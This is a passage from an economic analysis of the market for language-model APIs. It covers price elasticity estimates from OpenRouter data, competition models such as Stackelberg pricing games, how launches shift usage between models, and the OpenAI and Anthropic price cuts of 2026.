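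Across all the models, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand is inelastic and that the leading developers have pricing power. This correlation is weak evidence for either claim, because better models cost more and are used more, which hides the use they lose by costing more. Use could therefore vary little with price across models even if buyers care a lot about both price and quality.

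### Comparing hosts of the same model

Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by using open-weight models, which several hosts sell at different prices. Each of their 32,539 observations is one host's sales of one model on one day. They estimated:

log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ log(speed) + β₃ log(delay) + β₄ log(context length) + fixed effects

Here β₁ is the price elasticity, delay is the time until the first token arrives, and context length is the longest text the host accepts. Fixed effects are separate constants that remove whatever observations from the same day, model or host have in common.

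With fixed effects only for days, the estimated price elasticity was −0.55. Differences in quality distort this estimate because it compares different models. Adding fixed effects for each model moved the estimate to −1.08, because the regression then compares hosts of the same model. The last version has fixed effects for each model-host pair and each model-day pair, and gives −1.11. This estimate depends on whether a host sells more of a model, relative to the model's other hosts, on days when its price is lower than usual, so hosts that are always cheap and reliable don't distort it, and neither do surges in demand for one model.

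Suppose a seller charges $1 per million tokens and sells a billion tokens a day, for $1,000 in revenue. The table shows what a 10% price cut would do under each estimate.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Tokens per day | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | | 1,000 million | $1,000 |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, across models | −0.05 to −0.07 | 1,005 to 1,007 million | about $905 |
| Demirer and colleagues, day effects only | −0.55 | 1,060 million | $954 |
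| Demirer and colleagues, model effects | −1.08 | 1,121 million | $1,008 |
| Demirer and colleagues, host and model-by-day effects | −1.11 | 1,124 million | $1,012 |

Even in the last row, the seller's revenue rises by only $12, and it has to serve 124 million more tokens. The cut raises its profit only if a million tokens cost it less than about 9 cents to serve. Few hosts of open-weight models are likely to have costs that low relative to their prices, yet these hosts change prices often. Buyers may therefore respond more strongly to a single host's price than −1.11 implies.

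The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.7 to −1.5, so it is unclear whether a price cut raises or lowers revenue. Hosts also choose when to change their prices. If a host cuts its price because its traffic is falling, low prices will coincide with low sales and the regression will understate buyers' response. Demirer and colleagues call their elasticities preliminary.

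### When software chooses the host

OpenRouter's routing software may push the estimate in the other direction. When buyers let the software choose the host, it can send more requests to a host that cuts its price, even if no buyer notices the cut. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the price sensitivity they measured may come from the routing rule.

The effect could be large. If a router divided requests among hosts in proportion to 1/price², a small host that cut its price by 10% would receive about 23% more routed requests, because 1/0.9² is 1.23. If half its traffic came through the router and the other half came from buyers who ignored price, its sales would rise by almost 12%. That is close to the 12.4% in the last row of the table, although no buyer in this example responds to price.

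A host that wants more traffic on OpenRouter may not care whether a person or a program sends it, but the difference matters for predicting how buyers behave elsewhere. A company that buys directly from one host has no router to move its requests, so it may respond much less to a price change.

### From one host to the whole market

Demand for one host's service should respond more to price than demand for language models as a whole, because the host can win customers from its competitors. Suppose two hosts each sell a billion tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and gains 124 million tokens, of which 100 million come from the other host and 24 million are new use. The elasticity of demand for that host is about −1.1. If both hosts make the same cut, each gains only the 24 million tokens of new use, and the elasticity for the two together is about −0.2.

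A host or developer that cuts its price can win buyers from competitors, but a price cut across all models can increase use only if people do more with them. An elasticity of −1.11 for one host is therefore an estimate of how easily buyers move between hosts, and it puts a rough upper limit on the short-run response of the whole market. Aubakirova and colleagues' estimate of −0.05 to −0.07 covers hundreds of models, but it compares models at different prices, so it does not measure how total use would change if all of them became cheaper.

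### Estimates from 2026

The newest estimates are for individual models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used 11,004 weekly observations of 261 paid model versions on OpenRouter, from February 2024 to May 2026. Their main equation is:

log(version's share ÷ share of other options) = θ × capability − λ × log(price) + controls

The "other options" are free models and models that the researchers could not match to benchmark scores. The controls include speed, context length and constants for each developer and week. The researchers estimated λ at 0.69, which gives a price elasticity of about −0.7 for a typical version. At that elasticity, a 10% price cut raises token use by about 8% and lowers revenue by about 3%.

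Capability matters far more to buyers than price. Zhang and colleagues measured capability in standard deviations across the priced models, and the best available model improves by about one standard deviation a year. They estimate that an advantage of that size multiplies a version's share by about 15, and that a seller would have to cut its price roughly 50-fold to gain as much share without improving the model. If the true λ is twice their estimate, the equivalent price cut is still sevenfold.

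The researchers have good reason to think λ is larger. Expensive versions may have advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, and these would hide some of the effect of price. Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes prices without otherwise affecting demand. Zhang and colleagues used the launch of DeepSeek's cheap V3 and R1 models in early 2025 as an instrument. But rivals hardly changed their list prices, so the instrument mostly reflected which versions were already expensive. The same method seemed to work equally well when they applied it to every other eight-week period, so the DeepSeek launch was not a useful experiment. Their second instrument, the prices of similar-sized models at the cheapest hosts, explained price differences between versions but not changes in any one version's price.

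They therefore compared λ with estimates from two other sources. The first was buyers' response when developers of closed models changed a list price. Buyers move slowly, with about a third of the response arriving within three weeks and two thirds within two months. Allowing for this delay gives a λ of 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.49. The second source was profit margins. A seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price, so a profit-maximising seller would keep raising it until the elasticity was above one. Working back from a typical gross margin of 73%, the researchers obtained a λ of 1.4 if each version is priced on its own, and 1.9 if the developer accounts for the sales its versions take from each other. This calculation is reliable only if developers set prices to maximise current profit.

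Lisk (2026), in an honors thesis at New York University, estimated an average price elasticity of −0.78 from 27 weeks of OpenRouter data. Lisk also estimated that when one model's price rises by 10%, use of another model of the same type (open-weight or closed) rises by about 1.3% on average, while use of a model of the other type rises by less than 0.1%. Buyers seem to treat open-weight and closed models almost as separate markets, although this finding comes from a single platform.

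Zhang and colleagues' equation also shows how much the effect of a price cut depends on rivals' prices. A typical version gains about 0.7% in use if it alone cuts its price by 1%. If every paid version the equation covers makes the same cut, each gains only about 0.13%, all of it from the other options, which had 19% of use early in 2026. These estimates exclude any growth in total use, which the equation does not measure.

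Aubakirova and colleagues expected buyers to become more sensitive to price as models became more alike, but there was little sign of this by spring 2026. Zhang and colleagues found the same price sensitivity (λ) before and after May 2025. The effect of capability fell somewhat, probably because most use had moved to a few leading models of similar quality.

The price cuts of 2026 have not yet provided a cleaner test of how buyers respond to price. The best test would be a large price cut on a model that people already use, with no change to the model. Such cuts are rare, and Zhang and colleagues' main sample ends in May. In their data to October, prices of heavily used versions rose as often as they fell. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for instance, became more expensive in August 2026 after a cheap launch offer. Buyers still got better value mainly from new models, and a launch changes price and quality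 together.

### Does cheaper AI use more computing?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Fortune* that one economist has used this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, to explain why AI bills keep rising as tokens get cheaper.

Demirer and colleagues explain that the paradox requires a market-wide elasticity above one, ignoring the minus sign. Suppose competition keeps the price of a token equal to its cost, and that cost is proportional to the computing it needs. If better software cuts the computing per token by 10%, the price also falls by 10%. With an elasticity of −0.5, people use about 5% more tokens, so total computing falls by about 5%. With an elasticity of −1.5, they use 17% more, so total computing rises by about 5%.

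Their estimate for a single host, −1.11, is only just above one in absolute value, and the figure for the whole market must be smaller. They conclude that the paradox is unlikely in the short run. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, given the wide interval around the estimate and the effect of routing.

Whether lower prices increase total computing also depends on why prices fall. If a seller accepts a smaller markup, each token still needs as much computing as before, so any increase in use raises total computing. If a seller's costs fall but it keeps part of the saving as profit, its price falls by less than its cost, and use grows less than it would if the seller passed on the full saving.

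OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Their quality-adjusted price index, which gives more weight to popular models, fell by 71% a year, or about 27-fold over the same period. If lower prices were the only cause of the growth in use, the price elasticity of demand would be almost −3.

OpenRouter's token volume grew partly because prices fell, but also because the platform gained customers, models became able to do work they could not do before at any price, and coding agents began to send very long requests. New customers do not explain all of the growth, since Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing. Nobody knows how much of the growth would have happened at 2024 prices. Demirer and colleagues accept that the Jevons paradox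 may hold over longer periods, because firms need time to decide whether to use language models at all.

Aubakirova and colleagues see some evidence for the paradox in cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, whose use rose sharply as the cost per token fell. They did not test whether lower prices caused the increase, and some of it may have come from users switching from other models.

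Buyers can also spend their savings on better models, as OpenRouter's customers did in 2025. If a better model needs more computing per token, total computing can rise even if the number of tokens doesn't.

### What happens to older models after a launch

A new model can take users from its developer's older models or from rivals, or it can increase total use. Demirer and colleagues compared the use of leading models on OpenRouter in the 20 days before and after several launches.

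When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Buyers likewise moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet, although many stayed with the older version. The share of firms on Azure using the two most popular existing models also dropped steeply when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

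After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, in February 2025, total use on OpenRouter grew roughly in line with use of the new model, and the other leading models showed no matching decline. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a very large share within a week in August 2025, again without a visible effect on its rivals. Some coding tools offered it free at the time, so many of its tokens probably came from work that people would not have paid for.

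These comparisons assume that nothing else important happened around the launch. In an earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin, one of Demirer's co-authors, also found that launches differ widely in whether they attract new users or replace existing models. Fradkin presented the work at a workshop, and MIT FutureTech's summary of the workshop, *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, concludes that new models rarely draw demand from other developers.

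Zhang and colleagues followed frontier versions, those in the most capable tenth at launch, for a year and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The median frontier version lost half its share of OpenRouter's paid revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and about 96% within a year. The researchers attribute about four fifths of the first-year loss to newer versions from other developers, and 10% to 14% to the developer's own newer versions.

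Much of the disagreement comes from whether sales are measured in tokens or as a share of the market. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version's revenue had fallen by only 8%, but total revenue on the platform had grown about twelvefold, so that version's share of platform revenue had fallen by more than 90%. Rivals had won most of the new business without necessarily taking existing customers.

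Launches are also too frequent for a simple before-and-after comparison. Zhang and colleagues counted between 48 and 74 comparable rival launches during the life of each of four leading versions. An existing version's share fell by an average of 23% in the four weeks after such a launch, and by 21% in the few four-week periods without one.

Zhang and colleagues instead worked out who gained the lost share. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, remain equally attractive. They therefore took any fall in these versions' combined share as a measure of how much the alternatives had improved, and credited the improvement to the versions that gained share. They did not follow individual buyers, and they assumed that a new version takes share from all existing versions in proportion to their shares. When they allowed a developer's versions to be closer substitutes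 for each other, the portion of the loss due to the developer's own newer versions rose to about a third, while rivals still accounted for 79%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the older version would otherwise have gained share. Raising the minimum age from 26 weeks to a year cut the rivals' portion to 53%.

Data from individual applications provide stronger evidence that buyers switch models. Zhang and colleagues used archived records of the ten most-used models in each of 277 applications. Frontier versions lost about 5% of their remaining share within an application each week, slightly less than on the platform as a whole. A new frontier version typically reached an application's top ten within a week of launch. The platform-wide decline therefore cannot be due only to new applications choosing newer models.

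### What buyers pay for different kinds of work

People buy very different models for different tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that in November and early December 2025, the average programming token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.51 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results), compared with $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work.

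Aubakirova and colleagues found a similar ranking using the price buyers paid after cache discounts. Technology questions were by far the most expensive. Finance, health and marketing cost more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens, and translation, legal work and trivia cost less. Programming cost about the median and had the highest volume, followed closely by role-play.

Demirer and colleagues interpret these differences as differences in willingness to pay, but the price a buyer pays is only the least the work is worth to them. A law firm that pays 16 cents per million tokens might pay a hundred times as much if it had to, but finds a cheap model good enough. A better measure would be how many buyers leave when the price rises, but no study has estimated this separately for each kind of work. Zhang and colleagues had to assume the same price response for all twelve of their categories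 because their one instrument could not separate the categories.

A capability advantage of one standard deviation multiplied a model version's share about 20-fold in programming, less than twofold in trivia, and between about four and ten times in most other categories. Programmers also abandoned older models fastest. A frontier version lost half its share of programming tokens in nine weeks and half its share of role-play tokens in about seven months, but lost none of its share of translation tokens in its first year.

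Buyers may ignore even large price differences if the bill is small compared with the value of the work. Suppose a model costs 20 cents to use and saves a programmer ten minutes, worth $10. Halving the price would save 10 cents, while a slightly better model that saved another minute would be worth an extra $1. A translation service that processes millions of pages is more likely to choose on price, because tokens may be its main cost and readers may not notice a small improvement in quality.

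### How many models a firm uses

Multi-homing means using models from more than one supplier in the same period. A firm that already does this can respond to a price change by moving work between its suppliers, without setting up a new one.

In Microsoft's Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most firms using at least two models in June 2025 relied on one for more than 90% of their use, but a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms are trying out alternatives rather than assigning different tasks to different models.

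These figures are a poor measure of competition between developers, because firms that used two models on Azure were usually using two from OpenAI, and a firm partway through replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o would count as multi-homing. OpenRouter's customers more often use models from several developers, and Demirer and colleagues found that users of a single coding application chose different models at the same time.

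Some buyers stay with a model long after better ones appear. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter users by the month in which they started using each model. About 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among later groups. They suggest that these early users had found the first model able to do a particular job and built their software around it. But the researchers count anyone who returns at all as retained, so the 40% would include a customer who moved most of its requests to a newer model and left one old program running on Claude 4 Sonnet. The result is therefore compatible with the rapid loss of share inside applications.

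MIT FutureTech's summary suggests that testing a replacement may cost more than it seems, even on OpenRouter, where changing models takes almost no programming. Suppose a firm must spend $2,000 of staff time checking that a new model works as well as its current one, and the new model would cut its bill by 30%. A firm spending $10,000 a month would recover the cost in about three weeks. A firm spending $100 a month would need more than five years, and is probably right to ignore the new model. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for the speed of change in programming, where the largest buyers are coding agents that process trillions of tokens a week. A few very large buyers can therefore make a market look highly responsive even if most customers rarely switch.

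## Price competition between developers of closed models

If two developers had equal costs and sold models that buyers could not tell apart, each could win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, and they would keep undercutting until both prices reached marginal cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) describes a market in which at least two providers have already paid to develop the same technology, and each sets a subscription fee and a usage price. Buyers can hold several plans, but a second plan adds no new abilities, so they send all their work to the plan with the lowest usage price.

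Actual prices seem to be far above this benchmark. SemiAnalysis assumed margins of about 75%, a figure Zhang and colleagues also used, which would put prices at around four times marginal cost. One reason is that models differ in what they do well. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in all twelve of OpenRouter's categories of use. Google's models led in just over half, while Anthropic's had led in programming until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. Public price lists may also soften competition, because rivals can match a price cut within days, so the firm that cut first gains little.

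### The price of a successful answer

*Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) analyzes how much differences in success rates protect a developer from price competition. It assumes that a user sends a request, judges the answer and tries again until satisfied. If each attempt succeeds with probability V, the user needs 1/V attempts on average, so a model that charges p per request costs p/V per success. The user picks the model with the lower p/V for each task. A model that is twice as likely to succeed can therefore charge up to twice as much per request.

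Suppose the first developer's model succeeds on 80% of coding requests and 50% of letter-writing requests, and the second developer's model succeeds on 60% of both. The first developer charges 10 cents per request, so a success costs the user 12.5 cents in coding and 20 cents in letter writing. The table shows which model costs less per success on each task at three prices for the second model.

| Second developer's price | Its cost per success | Coding goes to | Letter writing goes to |
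|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cents | 11.7 cents | Second | Second |
| 10 cents | 16.7 cents | First | Second |
| 13 cents | 21.7 cents | First | First |

If q is the first developer's price and p is the second's, their costs per success are equal for coding when p/0.6 = q/0.8, or p = 0.75q, and for letter writing when p/0.6 = q/0.5, or p = 1.2q. The second developer therefore wins both tasks if it charges less than 75% of the first developer's price, and neither if it charges more than 120%. In between, each developer wins the task it does better.

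These ratios also limit how far above cost differentiation lets a developer price. Mahmood's model has no serving costs, but suppose each request costs either developer 5 cents to serve. If the second developer sold at cost, the first could charge up to 6.7 cents, a 33% markup, and keep the coding work. Likewise, the second could charge up to 6 cents, a 20% markup, and keep the letters if the first sold at cost. A developer could charge four times cost against a rival selling at cost only if its model were four times as likely to succeed. Differences in success rates alone therefore probably can't explain the margins that analysts estimate. Rivals must also be charging well above cost, or buyers must find it difficult or expensive to switch.

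The same rule works for prices per token, provided the cost of each attempt includes all its tokens.

### Why it helps to set a price second

In Mahmood's game, the first developer releases its model and sets a price, and the second sees that price before setting its own. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The second developer can always set its price low enough to win the task where it is strongest.

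In the example, the second developer's two sensible choices are to charge 12 cents and win only letter writing, or to charge 7.5 cents and win both tasks. Suppose each task has 100 users who pay for one request each, whatever the price. The second developer would earn $12 from letter writing alone or $15 from both tasks, so it charges 7.5 cents and the first developer earns nothing.

The first developer can't solve this by cutting its price. If it charged 5 cents instead of 10, the second developer could charge 6 cents and bring in $6, or charge 3.75 cents and bring in $7.50. The second developer would choose the lower price and still take both tasks.

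The second developer gains by cutting its price from 12 cents to 7.5 cents and taking both tasks if letter writing, its best task, accounts for less than 62.5% of all users, because the lower price is 62.5% of the higher one. Mahmood proves the general version for demand that falls exponentially as prices rise. The first developer earns nothing at any price if the ratio of the two switching points (here 0.75 divided by 1.2) is greater than the share of demand from the second developer's best task.

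Mahmood says that the first firm can be left with nothing when tasks are similar, meaning that the second model's success rate relative to the first's is about the same on each task. Even if the second model were 20% worse on every task, it could win them all by charging 20% less.

If letter writing had 140 users and coding 60, the second developer would earn $16.80 from letter writing alone and $15 from both tasks, so it would leave coding to the first. But to keep coding, the first developer must keep its price low. If it charged a high price, the second developer would also charge a high price for letter writing and lose some users, which would make it more attractive to take both tasks at a lower price. With these numbers and exponential demand, Mahmood's formula limits the first developer to about a quarter of the price it would charge without a rival.

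A developer that expects rivals to follow therefore needs a large lead on at least one task. With equal demand for both tasks, the first developer earns anything only if the second model succeeds on fewer than 48% of coding requests. It can charge as much as it would without a rival only if that rate is below about 19%.

Several of the assumptions make the first developer's position look worse than it is in practice. Each developer sells one model at one price, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell models of several sizes and can offer a cheap one for tasks where rivals are strong. Neither developer can change its price once set, so the first cannot respond to its rival's price. Mahmood points out that an early release can bring in data that improves the model, which the game leaves out.

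Leaving out serving costs also affects the result. If a request cost 8 cents to serve, the second developer would lose money at 7.5 cents and would not compete for coding. The revenue formula also counts one payment per user, although users pay for every retry. This does not affect the second developer's choice in the example, because its model needs the same number of attempts on both tasks, but in general the formula understates what a developer earns from a model that often fails.

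### A pricing game fitted to OpenRouter

*Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) estimates from real traffic how buyers trade price against other qualities, then calculates the best price. It uses OpenRouter data from April to July 2025 on 20 popular models and 20 applications. One seller sets a price first, and the applications then divide a fixed number of tokens among the models, whereas the second mover in Mahmood's game is a rival developer.

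Each application tries to minimise its total cost. The cost of sending a token to model j is:

price + w₁ × crowding + w₂ × delay − appeal

Crowding is a model's total traffic divided by its capacity, so each application's choice of model affects the others. Appeal is everything else that draws users to a model, such as quality and reputation. Suppose many small applications choose between two models with equal delays. One costs $2 per million tokens and has $1.50 more appeal than the other, which costs $1. After subtracting appeal, the $2 model is 50 cents cheaper, so applications move to it until its extra crowding offsets that 50-cent advantage.

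Guo and colleagues prove that there is exactly one stable division of traffic for any set of prices. They could therefore estimate w₁, w₂ and each model's appeal by adjusting an initial guess until the predicted traffic was close to the real traffic. For 13 models and eight coding applications, the fitted game explained about 90% of the variation in traffic (R² = 0.898).

They then picked one seller and searched for its most profitable price. An exact search took about ten minutes with eight models, so they trained a neural network to replace most rivals with one or two typical ones. The resulting prices earned the seller between 95% and 98.5% of the maximum profit and took one to five seconds to calculate. When they kept only the two cheapest rivals, the seller earned 52% to 58% of the maximum. A seller's closest competitors are apparently often not the cheapest models, which is consistent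 with the differences between models that Demirer and colleagues found.

The high R² overstates how well the game predicts traffic. The study had no data on capacity and estimated it by dividing a model's traffic by its speed, so the game already contains some of the traffic it is meant to predict. This definition also makes a model's crowding at its observed traffic equal to its speed, so the fastest models look the most crowded.

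Guo and colleagues calculate profit as price times tokens, without subtracting the cost of serving them, so the calculated prices are too low for a seller with high costs. They use only input prices, although output tokens usually cost several times as much. Total use is fixed in their game, so a price cut can only take traffic from other models. Only one seller chooses its price, while its rivals' prices stay fixed. They plan to extend the method to several price-setters, which would be necessary for it to describe a price war.

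### Stable prices and changing leaders

Between 2023 and 2025, sellers of closed models did not behave like the sellers in either game. In data from Demirer and colleagues, 1.8% of closed-model listings changed price in a typical week, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. Weighted by usage, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. At the weighted rates, a price would last about two years on average for a closed model and about ten weeks for an open-weight model.

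Guo and colleagues can calculate a new price in seconds, but developers seldom wanted to change their prices. This made them more like the developers in Mahmood's game, who set a price only once.

The leading models changed much more often than their prices. GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 had each held the top score on the Intelligence Index for roughly a year, but from April 2024 the lead passed to Claude 3.5, then Gemini 1.5 Pro, then OpenAI's o1. Usage shares shifted just as quickly. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter tokens reached 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both in late August. The ten most-used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens that month, and none had existed in February.

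Developers therefore competed mainly by releasing better models at similar prices, which is equivalent to a price cut under Mahmood's rule. If a new model succeeds 75% of the time and the old one 60%, at the same price per request, the cost per success falls by 20%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a year's progress in capability won as much share as a roughly 50-fold price cut, which suggests why developers preferred this approach.

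Closed-model prices sometimes fell sharply. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, without changing the model. Willison reports in *o3 price drop* that an OpenAI employee credited engineers who had made the model cheaper to run. The cut took o3 from well above the price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to below it.

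### The price cuts of 2026

Prices of closed models became much less stable in the summer of 2026. On 26 June, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 family in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra, the middle size, as competitive with the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the cuts came three weeks after the launch, whereas price cuts often come months later. Amazon made the same cuts to its own prices that day (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*, 2026).

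The table lists the main changes, with prices per million tokens. The dates and most of the prices come from the timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). The last two rows use the developers' price lists.

| Date | Change | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 |
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 |
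| 30 June | Anthropic launches Sonnet 5 at a temporary price | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| 24 July | Anthropic launches Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's temporary price permanent | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 |
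| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 |
| 22 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| By December | Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 |
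| By December | OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 |

Only OpenAI cut the prices of models already on sale. Anthropic still changed prices mainly through new versions, but these no longer cost the same as their predecessors. Opus 5.5 cost 20% less than Opus 5 for ordinary input and output. By December the two developers' most capable public models had the same input and output prices, each 20% lower than in September.

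Prices fell furthest in OpenAI's Luna line, by 90% for input and about 92% for output between June and the end of September. In the Sol line, input prices fell by 60% and output prices by two thirds over the same period. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable in performance to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched less than four weeks earlier at five times the price. In a comparison in Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026), Luna, a smaller model, matches the benchmark score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached in March, at about a thirteenth of the price per token. The saving per task would be smaller if Luna used more tokens than GPT-5.4.

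Some price cuts would not show up in an index built only from input and output prices. Fable 5.1 cost the same as Fable 5 for ordinary input and output, but the price of reading cached input fell from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Woolf estimates that this lowers the cost of coding agents by 70% to 75%, because 96% to 99% of their token expenditure is on cached input. That estimate is right if the percentages are shares of dollars spent, but too high if they are shares of tokens used. For example, an agent that used 97 million cached tokens, 2.5 million new input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens would cost $147 at Fable 5's prices and about $74 at Fable 5.1's, a saving of about half.

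Average prices also fell, unlike in 2025. Woolf cites figures from Vercel's service, where the average cost per token in the autumn was 43% of its April level, although total spending rose.

### Falling costs

OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute their price cuts to lower costs. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite some of the software that runs its models, which it says cut serving costs by 20%. Experiments that Sol designed also raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. The model looked for calculations that the chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip, according to OpenAI engineers quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this, according to Woolf.

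These gains are too small to explain Luna's price cut. If the two improvements are separate, together they lower costs by about 30% (0.80 divided by 1.15 is 0.70), while Luna's price fell by 80%. If Luna had the 75% margin that SemiAnalysis assumed for OpenAI's API, its launch price of $1 for input included 25 cents of cost. A 30% saving would reduce that cost to about 17 cents, so the new price of 20 cents would leave a markup of only about 3 cents. On that assumption, lower costs explain about 8 cents of the 80-cent cut. OpenAI also mentions years of earlier improvements, but it must have known about most of them when it set the launch price five weeks before.

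Costs alone also do not easily explain why the price cuts differed between the three sizes. OpenAI credits the same engineering work for all of them, yet on 30 July it cut Luna by 80%, Terra by 20% and Sol not at all. Smaller models may have gained more from that work, but probably not four times as much. Lower costs better explain the September prices, because GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 were new models and may have been designed to run more cheaply.

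### Cheap Chinese models

Cheap open-weight models from China put the most pressure on the smallest closed models. Axios mentions this pressure in its report on the July cuts, and The Decoder's headline was "OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut." Tom's Hardware lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, or about 54 cents per million tokens at a ratio of three input tokens to one output token. Luna's price for the same mix fell from $2.25, about four times V4 Pro's price, to 45 cents, slightly below it. Woolf concludes from OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task that Luna would have lost to V4 Pro without the cut.

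This explains why the cheapest model had the deepest cut, but it explains the timing less well. DeepSeek had released the first V4 models in April, so OpenAI knew roughly what it was competing with when it priced Luna at $1 in June. It may have expected buyers to pay more for a model from a familiar supplier and found they wouldn't. Earlier cheap Chinese models had also had little effect on closed-model prices. Zhang and colleagues found that rivals hardly changed their list prices after DeepSeek's launches in early 2025.

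### A fight for customers

OpenAI was considering a large price cut in June, before it announced the efficiency gains from Sol. Tech Brew's *How low can tokens go?* describes a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted to cut prices before Anthropic did and expected Anthropic to follow. Both companies were preparing to go public, and customers were growing more worried about AI costs. If the report is right, rivalry was a reason for the cuts from the start, and the efficiency gains made them easier to afford.

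Later pricing fits that account. OpenAI's August cut made GPT-5.6 Sol cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 5, which Outlook Business' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol prices for developers* lists at $5 and $25. A month later Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, the same as Sol's reduced price. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half that price. A week later it set the cached price of GPT-6.1 Sol at 5% of the input price, the same proportion Anthropic charged for Opus 5.5.

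Neither September launch could have been a response to the other, since neither company could have prepared one in a day. Each may have expected the other to cut prices and planned for it. Woolf attributes the pressure on prices to how easily programmers can now change models, often by switching a setting in their coding tool.

These moves resemble Mahmood's game, except that the second developer's advantage lasted only weeks. It could see its rival's price and undercut it, but the first developer could respond with a price cut or a new model. Prices can fall quickly this way even if nobody's costs change. They can also stop falling if both developers come to expect an immediate response. The identical prices of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could reflect either close competition or a reluctance to undercut.

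### Spare or scarce computing

A developer with idle chips loses little by serving more requests, so it has good reason to cut prices. If chips are scarce, each extra request displaces another customer's, so it does better to keep prices high. There is little public evidence on which of these applied in 2026. OpenAI said in July that it needed both more computing and more productive use of what it had, which suggests that it did not have many idle chips. On the same day it introduced a fast mode for Sol, with up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price, so it still charged a premium for the most demanding use of its chips.

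A chip shortage could even be a reason to make small models cheaper. If a customer moves routine work from Sol to Luna, each request probably needs much less computing, which frees chips for other uses. OpenAI recommends this in its announcement, with Sol planning a coding job and Luna carrying it out. But a lower price also attracts new work. The elasticities estimated for single sellers, around −0.7 to −1.1, would imply three to six times as many Luna tokens after an 80% cut, although the estimates don't come from price changes that large. Whether the July cut freed chips or used up more of them depends on how much of Luna's new traffic came from OpenAI's larger models, which OpenAI has not published.

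## Open-weight models and the firms that host them

Any firm with enough chips can sell an open-weight model without having paid to train it. Hosts of the same model can therefore undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of serving. This is one reason the Chinese models that competed with OpenAI's Luna line in 2026 were so cheap.

### One model, many hosts

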